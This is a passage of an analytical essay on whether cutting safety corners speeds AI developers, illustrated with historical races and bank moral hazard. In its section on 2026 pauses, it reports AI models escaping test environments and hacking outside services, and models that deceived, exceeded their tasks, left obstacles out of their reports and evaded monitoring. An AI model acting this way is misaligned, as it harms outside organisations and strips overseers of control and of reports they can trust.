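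A lead is harder to reverse when it lets Boris take things that Anna can never get back. If land or mineral rights go to whoever arrives first, a lead of a few years may decide who owns them. If he can seize what she already has, he may not need to keep growing. Carlsmith notes that some people expect defenders to have the advantage in a war between star systems, which would let a slower civilization keep what it holds. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this.

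Whether an early lead lasts also depends on how growth changes with size. If an actor with four times the resources adds only twice as much each year, the smaller one gradually catches up in relative terms. If the larger one adds four times as much, the ratio between them stays the same. If it adds more than that, as it might when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, even a small early lead keeps widening after the leader stops using the risky method.

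## What safety costs AI developers in time and capability

The 5 percentage points of extra growth that Boris got from his risky method are an invented figure. A real AI developer's gain from recklessness depends on how much time, money or capability it would have to give up for a given reduction in risk. Christiano's doubt that recklessness brings much influence is sound only if that amount is small.

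Safety testing takes time, and so does stopping a training run to fix a problem. Software that screens requests or monitors a model in use takes computing power. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other tasks and may turn away customers who meant no harm. Sometimes a developer decides not to release a finished model.

### Capability lost in training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much reasoning ability a model loses when it learns to refuse. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers), and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model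 on three sets of mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions, using an automatic moderator to count the harmful answers.

| Stage of training | Average accuracy on reasoning problems | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

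SafeChain halved the model's harmful answers but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Going from SafeChain's level of safety to DirectRefusal's therefore lowered accuracy by another 24 points, more than three times the initial loss, for about the same reduction in harmful answers.

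The loss of capability also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a second model, DeepSeek32B, scored only 1 point lower on the science questions, but it still gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time, down from 51 percent. A third, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

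A large developer would probably lose less. These models were small by commercial standards, and their safety training was crude, since DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors. Some of the harm was also mild. One "harmful" question asked for a Spanish swear word, which is much less serious than the failures Anna's test is meant to catch.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. Its method teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses several rewards that a program can verify. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, which freezes the parts of the model that matter most for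 reasoning while it learns to refuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier methods had reduced the loss but not quite eliminated it.

### Screening, monitoring and refused requests

A developer can also put a filter around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic built classifiers that detect attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

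A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that needed only 3.5 percent of the extra computation used by the previous generation. A first detector screens the traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a second classifier. If the previous generation used about as much extra computation as the 2025 version, the new system adds less than 1 percent to the computation for the model itself. Anthropic ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged one request in 2,000 for refusal. It was also the hardest to defeat of the versions compared. Boris would gain almost nothing by leaving out a safeguard that uses so little computation.

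Monitoring a model that can act on its own takes additional computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, and the most serious cases go to staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

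Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year (an invented rate) and all of it goes to monitored work. If monitoring means that the same results take 20 percent more computing power, the developer is about three months behind where it would otherwise be. If only a tenth of its computing power goes to monitored work, the delay is about ten days. Both delays stay the same from year to year because the overhead is a constant fraction. Boris would therefore get a one-time boost by skipping monitoring, and his growth rate would rise only if he could reinvest the savings in still faster growth.

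Average refusal rates can hide losses that fall on one group of customers. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol with tighter limits on help with cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the company conceded the limits obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws. OpenAI also said the new models were less useful than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity work that its rules allow. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, succeeding in 53.5 percent of attempts in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, against 31.5 percent for the older model.

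### Testing time and the size of a lead

The largest reported time saving is in testing before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this testing drastically. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless". These people said that testing had become less thorough, although better tools can make testing faster without making it worse.

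The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. The median lead at the top of that index has lasted about seven weeks, and open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best. If a developer finished the world's best model and tested it for six months while its rivals tested theirs for a few days, a rival would typically have been ahead for more than four months by the time the model was released. An equally good open model would have been available for about two months.

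That comparison overstates how much capability a developer loses by testing. While outsiders test a finished model, its developer can keep training the next one, and may use the finished model to help. Testing mainly delays sales. It also slows research when delayed sales leave less money to reinvest, or when the developer decides that the model is too dangerous to use even inside the company. Leads may also be longer than the index suggests, because it can cover only models that outsiders can test.

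### The pauses of 2026

Stopping a training run delays capability more directly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then halted *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. If that hold began soon after the July incident, it lasted about six weeks. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

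OpenAI's most advanced work slowed much more than its research as a whole after the company imposed further restrictions on Astra in August. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59 percent in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by about 17 percent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the increase offset most of the decline. If "most" means more than half, the total allocation fell by at most about 11 percent.

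Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September. Anthropic had already assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in April, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported, and this work took priority over research where necessary.

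OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several weaknesses in October, based on an earlier review, but had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

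The company also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an update than originally planned.

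These delays overlap, so they cannot be added together, but each is a large part of a seven-week lead. OpenAI's two training halts lasted 25 days in total, or about half of such a lead. The missing release caused a delay equal to between a third and nearly all of that lead. The delays are modest compared with the four-month gap to open models.

The long-run effect of these delays depends on how often they recur. A single delay of 25 days leaves a developer 25 days behind, but losing 25 days every year would reduce its growth by about 7 percent. For a developer whose resources grow by 70 percent a year (another invented rate), that is about 5 percentage points, as much as Boris gained from his risky method.

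The delays and lost capability described above come from the safety work that developers chose to do, and adequate safety could require more of both. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. According to the same documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some forms of monitoring. Seven extra weeks had not solved these problems, and nobody knows how many would have been enough.

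### Whether less careful developers are ahead

If recklessness gave companies a large advantage, we might expect the least careful ones to have the best models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest broad comparison of how careful they are. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4, xAI 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47.

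The capability rankings look fairly similar at the top. In early September, Willison (2026), who writes about language models, quoted scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61, and a Meta model also ranked ahead of Astra. Willison did not name any of the companies with failing safety grades as leaders.

Money alone could produce this pattern, since rich companies can afford both large safety teams and large training runs. Leaders may also need more safeguards because their models are more dangerous. The pattern therefore doesn't show that safety work makes companies faster. The index also records a lot about policies and disclosure but little about how long companies spent testing. Mistral could probably write a better safety policy without delaying its next model, and a company with an excellent policy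 may still skip an expensive test.

Its grades also predate the summer's incidents, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The two highest-ranked companies later disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. These companies may have had more incidents because their models are more capable, or reported more because the companies are more open. With only nine companies, these explanations are hard to separate.

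The grades are also relative to a low standard. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, so the index includes no developer whose plans the reviewers considered careful enough. Anna needs to know how fast Anthropic or OpenAI would have moved with more or less care, and she can't learn that from a ranking of different companies.

### Whether the pauses were the price of caution or of carelessness

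The halts of 2026 can be used to argue that recklessness slows down reckless developers. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its own investigation found that its training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour involved (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Acting on those signs might have taken a few days and saved several weeks. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the same argument. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its task. Customers don't want a model like that, so Boris might have withheld it too.

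However, OpenAI chose to stop for two weeks, partly because it wanted stronger evidence that its models would behave as intended. An indifferent developer would have fixed only what exposed it to lawsuits or lost customers, then restarted training. If those repairs took four days, Boris would have restarted ten days sooner than OpenAI after an identical incident. The four days are a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the pause the company needed to protect itself, but it probably didn't need all fourteen days.

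Boris would still do much of the safety work that OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, especially the work that protects his own network and makes his products reliable. He would gather less of the extra evidence about rare disasters, which is also the work whose effect on development time and capability is least well known.

Near misses could even help Boris. A frightening incident, whoever caused it, gives Anna a reason to stop and check her own systems, while Boris repairs the immediate fault and continues. Each incident then widens his lead unless something forces him to stop too. After the August pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that companies need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

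Voluntary restraint has become less dependable. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges, and that some companies had made theirs depend on what competitors do. Jackson credited OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but argued that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

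## Whether cutting corners sped up weapons and technology programmes

The race between AI developers isn't over, so nobody can yet tell whether the least careful of them will end up ahead. Some older races, in weapons, spaceflight, vaccines and driverless cars, have finished. In these, some competitors took risks that others avoided. It is clear who came out ahead, but much harder to tell whether the risks affected the result.

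### How to judge the time saved

Skipping a precaution saves time only if the precaution would have delayed the project. Suppose Boris skips Anna's month of testing, but his successor needs chips that won't arrive for another six weeks. He finishes no sooner than if he had run the test while he waited, because the testing wasn't on the project's *critical path*, the chain of steps that determines its finishing date.

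Accidents also cause delays. If skipping the month-long test creates a 10 percent chance of an accident that would stop work for 18 months, Boris saves one month for certain but loses 1.8 months on average. The shortcut saves time on average only if the chance of an accident is below one in 18. Nine times out of ten he still finishes a month early, which could be enough to win a single prize. But if he takes the same gamble at twelve milestones in a row, he has only a 28 percent chance of avoiding every accident.

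A historian measuring how much time a programme saved by cutting corners would need to know how the same programme would have gone with more care. Each programme ran only once, so firm estimates are rare. The record is also lopsided, because accidents lead to inquiries, while a skipped test that did no harm may leave no trace. Well-documented cases therefore probably exaggerate how often cutting corners backfires.

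Comparing a programme with a forecast or a plan doesn't show how much time recklessness saved. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how Americans tried after 1945 to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had originally promised a bomb in 1947. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, was therefore almost four years ahead of the CIA's forecast and about two years behind Kurchatov's promise.

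### Mayak and the first Soviet bomb

The plutonium for that bomb came from Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals. A reactor there turned some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant then extracted. The reactor started on 10 June 1948 (Diakov, 2011, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*). By January 1949 it was leaking cooling water so often that its operators had to shut it down and replace the aluminium tubes that held the fuel.

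Zhores Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, describes two ways to empty the reactor. The safe one was to drop the fuel blocks into a pool beneath it and send them on to the chemical plant, but that would have damaged many of the blocks, and there wasn't enough fresh uranium for a second load. The project's leaders chose the dangerous method, which was to pull the blocks out from above, sort them by hand and put the undamaged ones back. Staff and thousands of prisoners moved 39,000 highly radioactive blocks in 39 days, and the reactor restarted on 26 March.

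Medvedev doesn't estimate how much time this saved, but the dates narrow it down. According to Diakov, the first fuel spent about 100 days in the reactor and cooled for another 30 to 40 before chemical processing. Fresh fuel loaded on 26 March would not have been ready until August, so most of the plutonium in the first bomb probably formed before the shutdown. Diakov estimates that the reactor produced 16.5 kilograms in 1948, and a bomb of that design needed about 6. The safe method might therefore have led to a first test at about the same time. Kurchatov could not count on this, because nobody could calculate precisely how much plutonium the fuel contained.

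Without the hand-sorting, later bombs would have taken longer. Medvedev's figures imply that Central Asian mines supplied enough ore for about 50 tonnes of uranium metal in 1948, and the reactor held up to 150 tonnes. If imports doubled the supply, a complete new load would have taken about 18 months, or less if the chemical plant recycled the old uranium. On this rough estimate, the hand-sorting gained up to a year and a half of plutonium production but sped up the first test little, if at all.

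Mayak's managers also sent fuel to the chemical plant before it had cooled for as long as planned. Glen Reeves explains in his foreword to Kosenko's *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010) that they were under pressure to catch up with the United States. The hotter fuel increased the workers' exposure. Doubling a wait of 30 to 40 days would have delayed the first plutonium by about a month, but after that the plant could have produced just as much per month. Shortening the wait therefore brought a one-time gain, like the computing power that Boris saves by not monitoring his AI.

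The workers suffered serious harm for these gains. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that their average external dose was around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953, at least 40 times the average of recent decades. Medvedev cites official data recording 2,089 workers with radiation sickness from the period when plutonium production was starting up. The figures leave out prisoners, who had no radiation meters. Ignorance partly explains the exposure, since doctors then knew little about the long-term effects of radiation. Kurchatov knew more than most, yet he went into the reactor hall himself to sort fuel. He and his colleagues also believed that their own fate depended on the test, so they resemble leaders gambling to survive more than they resemble an indifferent Boris.

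### The river, the spies and the prisoners

Mayak's operators also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a river from which many villagers drank. This did little to speed up the 1949 bomb, because most of the radioactivity was released after the first test. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, date about 98 percent of it to between December 1949 and November 1951.

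Cutting corners may have helped later plutonium production at Chelyabinsk-65 by letting the plant run before it had proper waste storage. Cochran, Norris and Suokko report in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (1993) that a storage facility for the waste opened in 1953. Waiting for it would have delayed production by about four years, but a government that made storage a priority could surely have built it sooner. Even that facility proved unsafe. One of its tanks exploded in 1957 after the cooling failed, and the authorities evacuated about 10,200 people.

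About 28,000 people lived along the Techa River, and nobody warned them about the contamination. A later study found 37 cases of leukaemia among them, when 14 to 23 were expected. After a survey revealed the contamination in the summer of 1951, the operators diverted the waste into a lake and kept the plant running. They had started a second reactor in April 1950 and a third in April 1951, and they started a fourth in October 1951. The villagers' exposure did not slow the programme, whereas leaking tubes had stopped the first reactor for about two months.

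Some of the most useful shortcuts endangered nobody at the plant. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, credits Fuchs and a second spy, Theodore Hall, with saving one to two years. Soviet scientists also found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov thought this brought their first experimental reactor forward by a year. Both figures are educated guesses and the savings may overlap, but each looks at least as large as any time the exposed workers saved in reaching the first test.

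Forced labour probably mattered more than unsafe labour. Few people would volunteer for the remote uranium mines, and the Soviet uranium industry employed only about 500 people at the end of 1944. The secret police then took it over and brought in prisoners and deportees. The Central Asian plants processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore by the end of 1945 and 176,000 by the end of 1947, according to Medvedev. Mayak held 20,376 prisoners by then. Cochran and colleagues repeat an earlier report that 70,000 inmates built the complex.

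But coercion didn't make Soviet builders faster than free ones. The builders at Mayak took 25 months from the start of construction to a working reactor. The builders at Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State, took about 18 months, from March 1943 to September 1944. Forced labour let a country devastated by war find the workers at all. It also made it easier for the state to act on the enormous priority it gave the project. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, according to figures Holloway cites.

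### Hanford's own releases

In Hanford's first years, its managers also processed fuel after short cooling periods, and radioactive iodine escaped through the chimneys. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* puts the total iodine release between 1944 and 1957 at 27 petabecquerels, about 1.5 percent of what the Chernobyl accident released. The public learned of the early releases only in 1986, according to *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*. A study of 3,440 people who might have been exposed as children estimated an average thyroid dose of 174 milligrays. It found little evidence of extra thyroid cancer, but with only 19 cases it could easily have missed a small effect.

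Some of the risks taken at Hanford did not help produce plutonium. In December 1949 its operators processed barely cooled fuel in a secret experiment, later known as the Green Run, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plants from the air.

Mayak's workers received much larger external radiation doses than Hanford's, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. If exposing workers saved a lot of time, Mayak should have gone from a working reactor to a bomb faster than the Americans did. It took more than 14 months, and the Americans took less than 10. This isn't a fair test, because Hanford soon had three reactors and the United States was much richer. But the less careful programme was slower even with a copied design, so differences in safety can't have been the main influence on speed.

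### Racing to the Moon

Managers at Mayak could replace a sick prisoner, but space programmes depended on trained crews and expensive rockets, so accidents delayed them more. In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, was in a hurry to launch the first R-16, a long-range missile. When it developed faults on the launch pad, he had crews repair it with the fuel still on board. Draining and overhauling it would probably have taken weeks. On 24 October the second stage ignited, killing Nedelin and around a hundred others (counts vary). The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, just over three months later. The accident didn't delay Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight that April, which used a different rocket.

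Other shortcuts worked at first. On 12 October 1964 the Soviet Union launched Voskhod 1 with three men in a cabin adapted from a one-man craft. To make room, they flew without spacesuits or ejection seats. They landed safely and became the first crew of more than one, five months before the first two-man American Gemini flight. A second Voskhod flight made the first spacewalk in March 1965, eleven weeks before an American did. But Voskhod could not dock with another spacecraft, and after the second flight no cosmonaut flew for 25 months. During that gap, ten Gemini crews practised many of the skills needed for a Moon landing.

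The next Soviet craft, Soyuz, had failed in every uncrewed test flight before Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. He died the next day when his parachutes failed, and Soyuz did not carry a crew again for 18 months. The Americans had lost three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out in the pure-oxygen cabin of Apollo 1 during a ground test. No Apollo crew flew until more than 20 months later. The American halt was longer, yet Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969 and no cosmonaut ever did. During the halt, engineers kept working on the Saturn V Moon rocket and flew it without a crew in November 1967.

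Skipping a ground test probably harmed the Soviet Moon programme more than Komarov's death did. The N1, the Soviet counterpart to NASA's Saturn V, had 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, its builders never fired them all together on the ground. All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The second destroyed its launch pad, and the rocket did not fly again for nearly two years. NASA fired the Saturn V's first stages on the ground before they flew.

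The Soviet Union would probably have lost the race to the Moon even with a proper test stand for its N1 rocket. It committed to a Moon landing only in 1964, three years after the Americans. It also had less money, and rival design bureaus fought over what there was. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966. More testing might have produced a working N1 in the 1970s, but was unlikely to do so by July 1969.

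The United States also took risks to win the race to the Moon. NASA tested all three stages of the Saturn V together on its first flight, instead of adding them one at a time. In December 1968 it sent the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon on the rocket's third flight, although engines had failed on the second. Both decisions saved time and worked. Before Apollo 8, engineers had traced the engine failures and tested repairs on the ground, whereas the builders of the Soviet N1 could test a whole first stage only by launching it.

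### Sputnik V

Most of the danger in the space race fell on people who worked in it, but an unsafe vaccine endangers healthy members of the public, and an ineffective one gives them false confidence. On 11 August 2020 Russia approved the Covid-19 vaccine Sputnik V after trials on 76 people. Its *phase 3* trial, in which thousands of volunteers receive either the vaccine or a placebo, had not yet started. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, after its phase 3 results were available.

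Russia approved a COVID-19 vaccine 113 days before Britain did, but its mass vaccination began only three days earlier, in Moscow on 5 December, compared with 8 December in Britain. Russia still needed time to manufacture the doses, so early approval did little to speed up mass vaccination. It did allow some high-risk workers to receive the vaccine in the autumn.

Sputnik V's hasty approval turned out well medically. Interim phase 3 results published in the medical journal *The Lancet* in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, close to the roughly 95 percent reported for Pfizer's, although outside scientists questioned some of the data. The vaccine did worse commercially. Dozens of countries authorized it, but deliveries ran late, and neither the European Medicines Agency nor the World Health Organization had approved it by the end of 2022. Only about a third of Russians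 were fully vaccinated by October 2021. The hasty approval may have reduced trust in the vaccine, but many Russians were already suspicious of vaccines, and Sputnik V's second dose was hard to manufacture.

China's Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines weaken the case that haste was to blame. China also began giving them to selected workers before phase 3 results, in the summer of 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) approved both in 2021, and they became two of the most widely used vaccines in the world. Their makers had enormous factories and satisfied the WHO's inspectors, which seems to have mattered more than the early start.

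### Driverless cars

Uber tested its driverless cars on public roads with a human operator ready to take over. By early 2018 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving. That software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and agreed to hand the business to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020. By then the pandemic had also damaged Uber's finances.

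Cruise, which General Motors owned, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, 14 months before California allowed Waymo, Google's sister company, to do the same. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because they believed the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise never carried paying passengers again, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. By April 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

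Waymo's success over Cruise can't be credited to caution alone, because Waymo also had a long head start. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so Cruise was first in San Francisco but not overall. Waymo's parent company also had the money to wait. And Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been more open about the crash, in which case its most damaging shortcut was concealment rather than poor engineering.

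### Early firsts, lasting leads and who can stop the work

Voskhod 1, Sputnik V and Cruise's service in San Francisco all reached a milestone early and then fell behind. Repeated gambles would be expected to end that way, but only Cruise fell behind mainly because of an accident. Voskhod was a dead end, and Sputnik V had trouble with production and approval. Mayak, which had no customers to lose and no regulator able to close it, doesn't fit the pattern. Its managers exposed workers to radiation for years, and the Soviet Union still built up a larger stock of weapons-grade plutonium than the United States, according to Diakov.

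The longest halts don't always follow accidents that killed a programme's staff or destroyed its equipment, although we would expect them to if harming outsiders delays a programme less than those losses do.

| What went wrong | Who or what suffered most | How long the work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak's reactor leaks, 1949 | Equipment, then workers | About 2 months |
| Waste in the Techa, 1949–1951 | Villagers | Not at all |
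| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Staff and equipment | Just over 3 months |
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Crew | More than 20 months |
| Soyuz 1 crash, 1967 | Crew | 18 months |
| Uber crash, 2018 | A pedestrian | 9 months |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | A pedestrian | Paid rides never resumed |

The Techa villagers and the two pedestrians were all outsiders, but the public heard about Herzberg's death within a day, and California could withdraw Cruise's permits. The villagers did not know what was in the river, and nobody who knew was willing to close the plant. Mayak's prisoners were insiders, but that did not protect them because their managers could replace them. Harm slows a programme when it destroys something the programme needs, or when someone with the power to stop the work finds out and objects. Boris may lose no time if he can hide the harm he does, or if the people he harms have no influence over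 him.

All of these accidents left rivals free to continue, which a shared catastrophe would not. Waymo kept operating its cars while Cruise's were off the road, so Cruise's failure helped Waymo.

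## Tail risk and moral hazard in banking

A failed bank leaves customers to its rivals, as Cruise did to Waymo, but depositors, the state and sometimes the rivals have to cover part of its losses. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Banking provides better evidence about it than weapons or spaceflight, because thousands of banks have operated at the same time under different rules and many have failed.

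### What the owner of a bank can lose

Suppose Boris owns a bank with assets of 100. Depositors supplied 95, and he supplied the other 5, which is the bank's *equity*. Deposits earn no interest. He can choose a safe investment that earns 1 over a year, or a gamble that earns 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 with probability 0.1. On average the gamble earns 0.6 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30), so the safe investment is better for everyone combined.

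The gamble, however, is better for Boris. If it fails, the bank will have 70 left and owe 95. Because his liability is limited, he will lose only his 5, and the depositors, or the state if it insures them, will lose the other 25. He therefore expects to gain 3.1 from the gamble (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5), about three times what the safe investment offers him.

More equity makes the gamble less attractive to Boris. With equity of E (up to 30), he expects 3.6 − 0.1 × E from it, which is less than 1 only if E is above 26.

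| Boris's equity | His expected gain from safety | His expected gain from the gamble | Expected loss to depositors or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Boris knows the odds here and would hate to lose his money. But he can cause losses greater than his own stake, like Shavell's owner who cannot pay for the accidents he causes.

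Depositors who understood the gamble would ask for about 2.8 in interest to make up for the one-in-ten chance of getting back only 70. Boris would then expect just 0.6 from the gamble, so he would choose the safe investment. But insured depositors have no reason to ask what he does with their money. If the insurer charges every bank the same premium, the premium lowers his profit equally whichever investment he picks, so he still gambles.

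### How luck can pass for skill

A bank that has a one-in-ten chance of failing each year will probably fail within seven years. A *tail risk*, a small probability of a very large loss, can stay hidden for much longer. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, warned that fund managers had a reason to seek such risks. Investors compare managers over short periods, and a manager who sells insurance against rare disasters collects premiums and pays no claims in nearly all of those periods.

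Rajan pointed to insurers and pension funds that were selling guarantees against companies defaulting on their debts. Three years later the insurer AIG, which had sold many such guarantees on mortgage securities, needed a government rescue. He also described hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds. Between 1990 and 1997 their worst average loss in any month was 2.58 percent. In September 1998, after Russia defaulted, they lost 6.45 percent, and in October they lost 6.09 percent.

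Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how long a manager with no skill could appear skilled. Suppose he has $100 million and wants to report a return 10 percent above safe bonds. He sells contracts that pay out $110 million if the stock market falls below a certain level by a certain date, and he sets the level so that buyers will pay $10 million for them. He now holds the $110 million he might owe. The chance that the market falls that far is at most one in eleven. He reports a 10 percent gain unless that happens, in which case he owes the buyers the whole fund.

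If he repeats this every year for ten years, he has a 38.6 percent chance of never failing. Hedge funds commonly charge 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of excess profit. On those terms, a skilled manager who earned the same returns honestly would collect over $80 million in fees in ten years, and the imitator could expect more than $40 million.

Foster and Young took the idea from David Gale's strategy-stealing argument about a board game. Their imitator doesn't need to know the skilled manager's strategy, because he copies only the results. This adds a difficulty for cautious actors that Christiano's assumption doesn't cover. Besides being unwilling to copy a reckless rival, they may be unable to show investors that they differ from him. Foster and Young add that it hardly matters to investors whether the imitator is a fraud or sincerely believes he can beat the market.

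### Whether owners with more to lose take fewer risks

An owner whose bank fails also loses the bank's future profits, which economists call its *charter value*. If Boris's banking licence were worth more than 21 to him, he would choose safety even with equity of 5, because failure would cost him more than 26 in all. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Rules that limited competition had made banks valuable to own, and when competition increased, owners had less to lose if their banks failed.

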